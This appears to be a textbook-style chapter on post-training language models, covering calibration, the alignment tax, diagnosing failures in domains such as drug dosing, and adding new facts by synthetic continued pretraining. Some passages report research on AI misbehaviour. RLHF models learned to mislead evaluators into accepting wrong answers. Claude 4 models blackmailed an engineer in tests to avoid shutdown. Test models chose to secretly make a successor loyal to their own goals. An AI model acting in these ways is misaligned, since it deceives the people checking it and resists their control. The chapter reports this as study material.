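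Post-training improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA but made its calibration worse. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. RLHF instead rewards the answers raters prefer. If raters favour a confident tone, RLHF can raise an answer's probability even though the answer is no more likely to be true.

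Some of the lost information was recoverable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave to their answers with the confidence they expressed when asked for a number. It grouped the answers by confidence and measured how often each group was right. For both models, stated confidence matched accuracy substantially better than token probabilities did, even after a standard correction for overconfidence.

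### The alignment tax

A model can also lose abilities during alignment training, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. InstructGPT was an early example. Ouyang and colleagues tested the largest models on DROP, whose questions about a passage may require counting or arithmetic, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. They gave the models no worked examples.

| Model | DROP (F1 score) | HellaSwag (% correct) |
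|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 78.1 |
| After SFT | 15.8 | 75.3 |
| After SFT and RLHF | 13.1 | 74.3 |
| After SFT and RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 15.2 | 80.7 |

Most of the loss on DROP appeared during SFT, before the model trained on any comparisons. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag but recovered little on DROP. Some of the DROP loss may come from the scoring, since F1 measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a wordier answer can lose marks even if it is correct.

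In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) separated changes in format from errors more carefully. Yuan took a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had already gone through SFT on questions about company filings and trained it on 549 pairs of answers, using a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of each answer and adds an SFT term. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis, and the rejected one was a shorter version without its numbers and dates. In the rest, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

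Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested the model on three tasks, with 160 questions each. Average accuracy barely changed on extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage (97.5% to 97.0%), but it fell from 98.8% to 95.2% on writing a tool call in a fixed format, and from 93.8% to 63.6% on sorting requests by replying with one of five labels. The final sorting score varied from 49% to 77% between runs, so a single run would not have given a reliable estimate of the drop.

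By the end of training, the model chose the wrong valid label for about 26% of the sorting questions and failed to give a valid label for another 11%. Some invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, were plausible. The worse performance may be because sorting required the shortest replies, while most of the training pairs favoured long ones. Yuan does not claim that three tasks establish this explanation, and performance on extraction held up even though that task also differed from the training pairs.

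More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before. The SFT term therefore seems to have protected the preferred answers but not performance on the sorting task. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment cannot show which part of the loss function hurt performance.

Halfway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict scoring and 98.8% when Yuan accepted equivalent forms, such as "Item 1" for "1". The model had changed how it wrote section numbers, but a developer who relied on the strict score would have concluded that it had lost an ability.

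### Better reasoning from ordinary conversations

Preference training can also improve abilities that it does not directly target. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with three models that write out a reasoning trace before their final answer. The models had learned to reason from worked solutions but had not gone through RLHF. Each model wrote five responses to each general conversational prompt, and the researchers used an existing reward model to select the best and worst final answers for DPO.

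DPO is harder to apply to a reasoning model because many different traces can lead to the same answer. Ideally, the loss would use the answer's total probability across all possible traces, but there are far too many to add up. Developers normally use one sampled trace instead, which makes each training update noisy because traces can vary widely in length and probability. Zhu and colleagues combined this single-trace loss with a second DPO loss on answers that the model wrote with its reasoning turned off. The second loss ignores the reasoning process but is much less noisy.

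The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | DPO | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The smallest and weakest model gained the most, 4.0 points, of which ordinary DPO had already produced 3.1. The other two models gained less than 2 points. Each model trained on its own answers to general conversational prompts, so the training more likely elicited mathematical ability the models already had than taught them new mathematics.

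The effect on conversation was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the combined method raised its win rate from 15.7% to 26.1%. The method also raised the model's mathematics average by 1.8 points.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

A reward model learns from raters' judgements, including their mistakes. If an answer looks right and the rater has no time to check it, training rewards the answer for looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect. People judged whether answers a model gave before and after RLHF were correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with known answers. The study took 150 hours of human work and covered QuALITY (questions about long passages) and APPS (programming problems).

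After RLHF, the rate at which the evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on QuALITY and 18% on APPS. The researchers had used ordinary training methods and had not tried to make the model deceptive. If a hospital tested a chatbot by asking busy staff whether its answers looked right, approval might rise while accuracy stayed the same. These models are now old, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones, but any training that relies on unaided human judgement still rewards wrong answers that look right.

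### Why perfect raters would not be enough

Better raters would reduce this problem, but training on comparisons alone can still produce a model much worse than the best one available. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this can happen even if raters never make mistakes and will compare as many answers as the developer likes.

They picture a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model cannot recognise the ideal strategy for every question, so it must often use one strategy for many of them. Training therefore resembles an election in which the strategies are the candidates and the questions are the voters. Each question's vote is a ranking of the strategies by how well they answer it.

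Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. The following numbers fit an example that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi constructed, in which the model cannot distinguish between three questions and must use one strategy for all of them.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
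|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Usefulness on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Usefulness on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total usefulness | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C is the most useful overall, but it comes second on every question, so A wins. The rankings show that A beats C on the first two questions, but not that the difference is tiny or that A fails completely on the third.

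The researchers prove that no method of learning from rankings alone works in every case, though another voting method might handle this example. For any pretrained model and any such method, there is a training goal for which the resulting model falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. To prove this, they group together questions that every version of the model would treat in nearly the same way, then choose a goal for which each group needs a different strategy.

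This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how much an ordinary training run loses. It also assumes that rankings contain no information about how strong a preference is, but disagreement among real raters can provide some. If 95% of them prefer one answer, it is probably better by more than if 55% do. Earlier researchers had shown that comparisons contain enough information to find the best model when disagreement follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi reply that nobody can verify such an exact match, and that a different version of the formula makes the possible loss even greater.

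They connect the theory to reasoning through backtracking, in which a model stops, reconsiders a step and tries again. Backtracking is like strategy C. It wastes time on an easy problem but corrects the answer when the model has made a mistake. Models are poor at detecting when it is needed. Most of the backtracking the researchers examined in DeepSeek-R1's answers served no purpose.

To see how a rater might treat backtracking, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them, using either the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their labelers or a brief request to pick the better response. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases under both sets of instructions.

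The rater here was a model. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, but training on that preference could make the trained model less likely to check its work on a harder problem. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning from the rater. Zhu and colleagues scored only the final answers, as DeepSeek-AI had done, and their models' mathematics scores rose.

A small number of scores from raters, showing how good an answer is or how much better it is than another, also helps a great deal. With these scores, a known voting method keeps the loss below a fixed factor, however many strategies there are. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. One way to get these scores is to grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

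### How earlier training affects alignment

As well as giving answers that users like, alignment can mean acting as a model's developers intend when the model could deceive them or resist their control. Post-training targets this behaviour too, but the result also depends on what the model learned earlier.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying what the training text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

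The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained without the discussion of AI, 51% for the one trained with stories of bad behaviour and 9% for the one trained with stories of good behaviour. On another set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the stories of good behaviour reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those of bad behaviour had no effect.

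All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 comparisons, but they still differed afterwards. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The model trained on stories of bad behaviour ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so bad examples in pretraining do not always lead to worse behaviour later. The researchers suggest that more exposure to the behaviour may have made it easier to target in post-training. The post-training data focused on harmful requests from users, not on deception or power-seeking by the model, and more relevant data might have reduced the differences further. The extra documents lowered average performance on seven ability tests by 2 to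 4 percentage points.

The documents still worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. The post-trained model then had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to alignment data that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model use tools and act by itself. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

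The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of acceptable behaviour in cases like those in three misalignment tests. This reduced the average misalignment rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF worked worse, apparently because its ratings were unreliable in these situations. Training on examples in which Claude explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

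Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on those 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour, so the advice training carried over to other situations more successfully.

The quality of the answers mattered as much as the choice of situation. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, no better than in the first attempt with test-like cases.

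Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, then on a small set of ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

When the researchers turned the same documents into chats, the models learned less of the constitution's content. The researchers suspect that pretraining accustoms a model to learning facts from documents, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use those facts.

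## Finding out why a model fails in a domain

Before training anything, developers can often find out why a model tells a nurse the wrong dose. They start by varying the prompt and the opening of the answer, because a bad prompt can make a model fail every later test. Then they sample many answers, supply the relevant document, and test each component skill separately.

### Varying the prompt and the opening

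A base model's score can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Half of the correct answers began with a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14% of the wrong ones.

The researchers then started every answer with two tokens, this punctuation followed by "Okay", and let the model write the rest. Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. The openings made answers longer, but length alone does not explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long and scored lower than no opening.

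When the researchers ran reinforcement learning on Olmo-3-7B themselves, the model's chance of starting with the "Okay" opening unprompted rose from 14% to 65%. Much of the gain from training therefore seems to have come from the model more often using an opening that already worked.

The opening word helps because the model has learned to associate it with reasoning, so another word can work nearly as well. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training text. The researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample and repeated the mid-training. A model trained on the unedited sample solved 2.4% of the problems when its answers had to open with "Chicken", and in one case it made up a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited sample solved 37.2% with "Chicken" and 38.3% with "Okay", which still worked because the model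 had learned that association before mid-training. When the researchers also put "Okay" in front of questions in the training text, the model began writing questions after it, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

Developers can look for a good opening without knowing the right answers. Wang and colleagues took 20 openings the model was already likely to use and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening. They kept the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most. On Olmo, the chosen opening came within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training data was different.

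Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness when the model repeats the same mistake. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on clinical reasoning questions. On average, the models scored 0.87 for consistency across repeated answers but only 0.25 for accuracy.

For the nurse's question, a developer might ask the model to state the dose per kilogram before calculating, or begin its answer with "The guideline dose is". If that reliably produces 7.5 ml, a better prompt may be enough.

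### Sampling many answers

If the best prompt still gives wrong answers, the next step is to ask the same question many times. Suppose a model writes $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct. The standard estimate of the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ wrong answers, divided by the number of ways to pick any $k$ answers. With 64 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 62/64, or 3.1%. For 16 attempts, most of the terms cancel, leaving 1 − (48 × 47)/(64 × 63), or 44%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true chance over many repetitions. A simpler method treats 3.1% as the exact success rate and calculates 1 − (1 − 0.031)^16, or 40%. Its estimates are too low on average.

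A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k suggests that the model has an ability that training can bring out. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, collected logic problems that a model failed at first but solved at least once in eight further attempts, and trained it on its own correct answers to them. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's single-answer accuracy from 50.3% to 62.6% on one test and from 55.4% to 70.7% on another. Extra attempts let Qwen2.5-7B solve only about another 2% of the test problems, and the same kind of training raised its accuracy by just 0.3 points.

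Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on failures chosen with an answer key. Llama had not solved about half of these problems in any attempt. Its accuracy was 9.5 and 6.9 points lower on the two tests than when it trained on problems it could sometimes solve. Most of the difference came from new mistakes on problems it had previously got right.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. If none of 64 answers is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, since a model with that rate would fail 64 times in a row about 5% of the time. A model also gets no credit for an answer if it runs out of tokens before reaching its conclusion. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found that raising the token limit could change pass@64 by more than fifty percentage points.

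Guessing causes the opposite error. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32. That range may suit comparisons between models, but it allows too few attempts to rule out a rare ability. A better solution is to ask questions whose answers are hard to guess, as Taşaltı and colleagues did by removing the options from multiple-choice exam questions. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, so their models may have solved some problems on later attempts by guessing.

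Another approach is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a version of pass@k that counts a correct answer only if a judge model also approves its reasoning. To test such judges, Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Three judge models had approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and they approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. Because judges can miss such errors, a person should read the reasoning behind at least a sample of the correct answers.

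A model can also get a test question right because it memorised the answer. Changing the details helps to expose this. If we change the child's weight to 16 kg, the right answer to the nurse's question becomes 10 ml, and a model that still gives 7.5 ml has probably memorised that answer.

### Supplying the document

If the right answer never appears, the model may be missing a fact. Developers can test this by putting the relevant document in the prompt. A model that answers 7.5 ml once it has the guideline can do the calculation, but one that still answers 75 ml has a different problem.

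For *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues wrote 639 questions based on published reports of unusual medical cases and had physicians check them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without help and up to about 82% when a search system supplied relevant reports. Many of its errors therefore occurred because it lacked the relevant information or failed to recall it.

But the models still made many mistakes when they had the exact report behind the question. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, more than 40% of these mistakes came from doing a different task from the one set, such as recommending several treatments when asked for the next step, and better retrieval would not fix this.

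Small models may not use the document at all. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers from four models with up to 7 billion parameters, given when the models had a passage containing the correct answer. Between 61% and 100% of each model's wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. A developer can check for this by first asking the model to copy out the sentence that gives the dose. If it cannot, its wrong answer is not evidence of weak reasoning.

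Supplying the document also doesn't show whether the model never learned a fact or learned it but fails to recall it, because the document helps in both cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed a way to tell these cases apart, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions about it correctly without the passage, two of which reversed the fact's direction. For instance, a model might say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

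GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Thinking before answering let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. The models had the most trouble recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is probably well represented in pretraining, so these figures may be much too optimistic for a hospital's own guideline.

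The main cause of failure also depends on the model. *LiveMedBench* (2026) looked at the 100 lowest-scoring medical cases for each of six models. Among the leading models, gaps in knowledge accounted for 0% to 8% of errors, while failures to consider the patient's circumstances accounted for 35% to 48%. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the descriptions on which these categories are based. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors reviewed 75 examples of a small model's reasoning and found that the main problem was limited medical knowledge.

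Ordinary exam scores can hide the difference between knowledge and reasoning. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and estimated that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. A model can therefore do well overall by recalling facts.

### Testing each component skill

Developers can look for a weak step by testing each step of a task separately and giving the model everything it needs for that step. The nurse's model must recall the dose per kilogram, multiply it by the child's weight and convert the result into millilitres. To test the conversion, the developer gives the model the correct number of milligrams, so that an earlier mistake cannot affect the answer.

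Jullien and colleagues paired each of their clinical reasoning questions with simpler questions about the knowledge it required. In one case, a woman with severe kidney disease was taking a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The main question asked whether the notes supported a claim that the treatment would control her blood sugar and protect her heart and kidneys. The simpler questions asked whether the dose was unsafe for someone with her condition. Across all cases, the models averaged 92% on the simpler questions and 25% on the main ones.

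The models had much of the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it. The size of this gap is less certain, because the study used only ten examples of each of four kinds of reasoning. On the simpler questions, models also only had to judge whether a statement was true or false, which is easier than recalling a fact unaided. Some of the expected answers are debatable too. For example, the study counts the claim about metformin as contradicting the notes, but an unsafe dose could still lower blood sugar.

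Developers may choose the wrong components to test, especially if they assume the model solves a problem the way a person would. They can instead start from the model's failed attempts. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, searched models' attempts for phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers. For OLMo2-1B on grade-school mathematics, one such phrase was "Let's recheck", and only about 6% of the attempts containing it succeeded. For Qwen3-4B on harder problems, one was "the inverse of A", a matrix operation, and none of the 56 attempts containing it succeeded.

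The researchers then retrieved 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing such phrases and used it for continued pretraining before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded 50% of the time, but those containing "Let's recheck" hardly improved. Inverting a matrix is a set procedure that a textbook can teach, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can find its mistake. But the overall benefit was small. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 44.7% on eight mathematics and science tests if it had been trained on the extra text and 44.0% if it had not.

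A model may also have every component skill and still fail to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to teach a small model to recall facts from training and to reason about new facts in the prompt. After learning these skills separately, the model correctly answered 35% of questions that needed both, compared with 90% for a model trained directly on such questions. But when the questions involved types of relationship that neither model had practised, the directly trained model scored 18% and the other scored 24%.

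### Primitives and Paths

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, combines repeated sampling with component tests to predict whether reinforcement learning will help. The framework uses two measurements. Full-solution support is how readily a model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. Coverage of component skills, which Qu calls atomic primitive coverage, is the success rate on the least reliable component:

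$$\hat{c}(x)=\min_j q_j(x)$$

Here $q_j$ is the model's success rate on component $j$ of problem $x$. If the nurse's model recalls the dose 90% of the time, multiplies correctly 99% of the time and converts to millilitres correctly 60% of the time, its coverage is 60%.

The two measurements define three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, both are high. The model already produces complete solutions, and reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.
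- In the composition-limited regime, coverage is high but support is low. The model can carry out each step but rarely puts the steps together.
- In the acquisition-limited regime, both are low. The model probably needs to learn at least one of the skills before reinforcement learning can help.

If a model solves the whole problem but fails a component test, the test is probably at fault. The model may be using another method, or it may have memorised the answer. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. A large improvement suggests the model has trouble assembling the solution.

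Qu tested the framework on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

Qu taught some copies of each model only F and others both operations. Some of these copies then received 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of new problems the copies solved in a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

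| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After only 100 combined examples, both Qwen models solved some problems and improved substantially.

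Gemma improved without those examples. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to work. Its results on the test problems had not shown this, so developers should also sample answers to the problems they plan to train on.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked well after a model had learned the component skills separately. This doesn't contradict the results above, because their model could already answer about a third of the combined questions and so had plenty of successes to learn from.

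The component tests were less informative. Models that had seen G only in combined examples scored almost zero when tested on it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts. The framework also has no principled way to set the boundary between high and low, and real medical or legal problems are much harder to divide into components.

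### From symptom to treatment

If a model cannot combine its skills, more training on each one may not help. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on single skills did not reliably improve combined tasks, but that training on combined tasks improved them substantially and largely preserved or improved the single skills. The table lists a first fix to try for each pattern of results and the mistake most likely to cause a wrong diagnosis.

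| Symptom | Likely cause | First treatment | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt or opening produces the right answer | The old prompt did not elicit the ability | Keep the new prompt, or use a little SFT to make the behaviour the default | Trusting agreement when the model repeats the same error |
| Some sampled answers are right | The ability is unreliable | RLVR, or SFT on the model's own correct answers | Counting guessable answers or memorised test items |
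| The document helps, and the model can also complete the original passage without seeing the fact | The model stored the fact but does not recall it | Let the model reason first, or train it to recall the fact | Using a passage that gives the answer away |
| The document helps, but the model cannot complete the original passage | The fact is missing | Retrieval, or training on documents that contain the fact | Testing with only one passage |
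| The model fails with the document, and also fails one component test | A skill is missing | Continued pretraining or SFT on examples of that skill | Choosing the wrong component skills, or overlooking that the model ignored the document |
| The model passes every component test but never produces a full solution | It cannot combine its skills | SFT on some complete solutions, then RLVR | Sampling too few answers to show that the ability is absent |
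| The model produces full solutions but fails a component test | The test is faulty, or the model is using a shortcut | Read the successful answers and choose new components | Training a skill that the model does not need |
| Answers stop before reaching a conclusion | The length limit is too low | Raise the limit and test again | Treating unfinished answers as failed reasoning |
| The answer is right but hard to find or use | The form does not suit the user | Preference optimisation | Using raters who cannot check the facts |

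## Adding facts the model never learned

A model that was never given a hospital's dosing guideline can only guess at the dose. Developers can supply the guideline with every question or train its content into the model's weights. Fine-tuning the model on a few sentences that state the dose usually works badly.

### Why a few statements are not enough

Suppose the training text says that the dose of a syrup is 15 mg per kilogram. Next-token training makes "15 mg" more likely after the name of the syrup. It barely helps the model answer the reverse question, such as which medicine the ward gives at 15 mg per kilogram, because the model was not trained to produce the name after the dose. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model must train on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn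 it. Famous facts appear on the web in that many forms, but a hospital's guideline may exist in only one.

Training on the documents themselves does not provide this variety. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, then asked it questions about the passages without showing it the text. Training on a single passage raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%, and training on 200 passages together lowered it to 32.2%. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, and it answered questions about them less accurately than before.

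### What fine-tuning on unknown facts does

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage what the model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. In their experiment, a hallucination is a wrong answer about something the model had some knowledge of before fine-tuning.

The researchers first tested which facts the model knew. They took questions and answers built from Wikidata, a public database, and put each question to the model in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

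The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on test questions about other facts peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and test accuracy for a set that was half known and half unknown had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

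A simple formula fitted the results across all the sets:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In the half-and-half set, learning every known example adds 3.65 percentage points to accuracy, and learning every unknown example subtracts 4.15. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question absent from training, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model more likely to be wrong about who founded a company.

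The damage was worst when all the examples were unknown. After 50 passes, the model recalled only 55.8% of the test facts it had reliably given before fine-tuning.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two possible explanations from other research for why learning new facts can cause hallucinations. The first is that a fine-tuned model may imitate the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data, here by confidently naming a person or place. The second is that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

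Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know" each limited the harm. With the changed answers, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it was trained, but it answered fewer than 60% of all questions. The most useful training examples were facts that the model already got right some of the time, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly elicits existing knowledge.

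None of these remedies teaches the model the new facts. The study used one model, short answers, and a single question format for each fact. It is therefore strong evidence against adding facts that way, but it does not show whether more varied training would work.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., June 2026) shows how easily a developer could mistake guessing for learning. Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini software library. The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, though often with extra details. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

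The researchers then tested the model in four stages on 39 function and parameter names that were new to it, dropping each name once the model failed on it. The model could describe 23 of them. Given a description of a task, it could supply the right name for 9 of those 23, and it could pick only 1 of those 9 from a list of similar names. It failed to recognise that this last function resembled one in another product.

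The model described 20 of the 23 names whose meaning is easy to guess, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the other 16. It apparently inferred many of the descriptions from the names. The model is old, the dataset is small, and the fine-tuning method trained new weights equal to about 1% of the total, so these results are better evidence about low-compute fine-tuning than about what larger training runs can achieve.

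### Making a large corpus from a small one

Synthetic continued pretraining supplies the missing variety by having a language model write it. The method usually goes as follows:

1. Collect the documents that contain the new facts.
2. Put each document in a language model's prompt and have the model rewrite it many times, in different forms or with a different focus.
3. Label each rewrite with its source, such as the title and date of the guideline, so that the trained model can connect the facts to it.
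4. Mix in some general text, often about 10% of the total, to help the model keep its earlier abilities.
5. Continue pretraining on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.
6. Test the model on questions about the documents without showing it the documents.

The rewrites should contain no facts missing from the source, but they can state connections that the source leaves implicit. One page of a guideline might give the dose as 15 mg per kilogram, and another might give the syrup's concentration as 120 mg per 5 ml. A rewrite that covers both can state that the dose is 0.625 ml per kilogram, a connection that a model trained only on the two pages might never make. The rewriting model can also introduce errors, so a hospital would need to check every dose in the synthetic text against the original.

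Yang and colleagues' **EntiGraph** produces these connections systematically. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how each pair and each group of three are related. A document with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can yield a lot of text. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 1.3 million tokens of text from the QuALITY reading test into 455 million.

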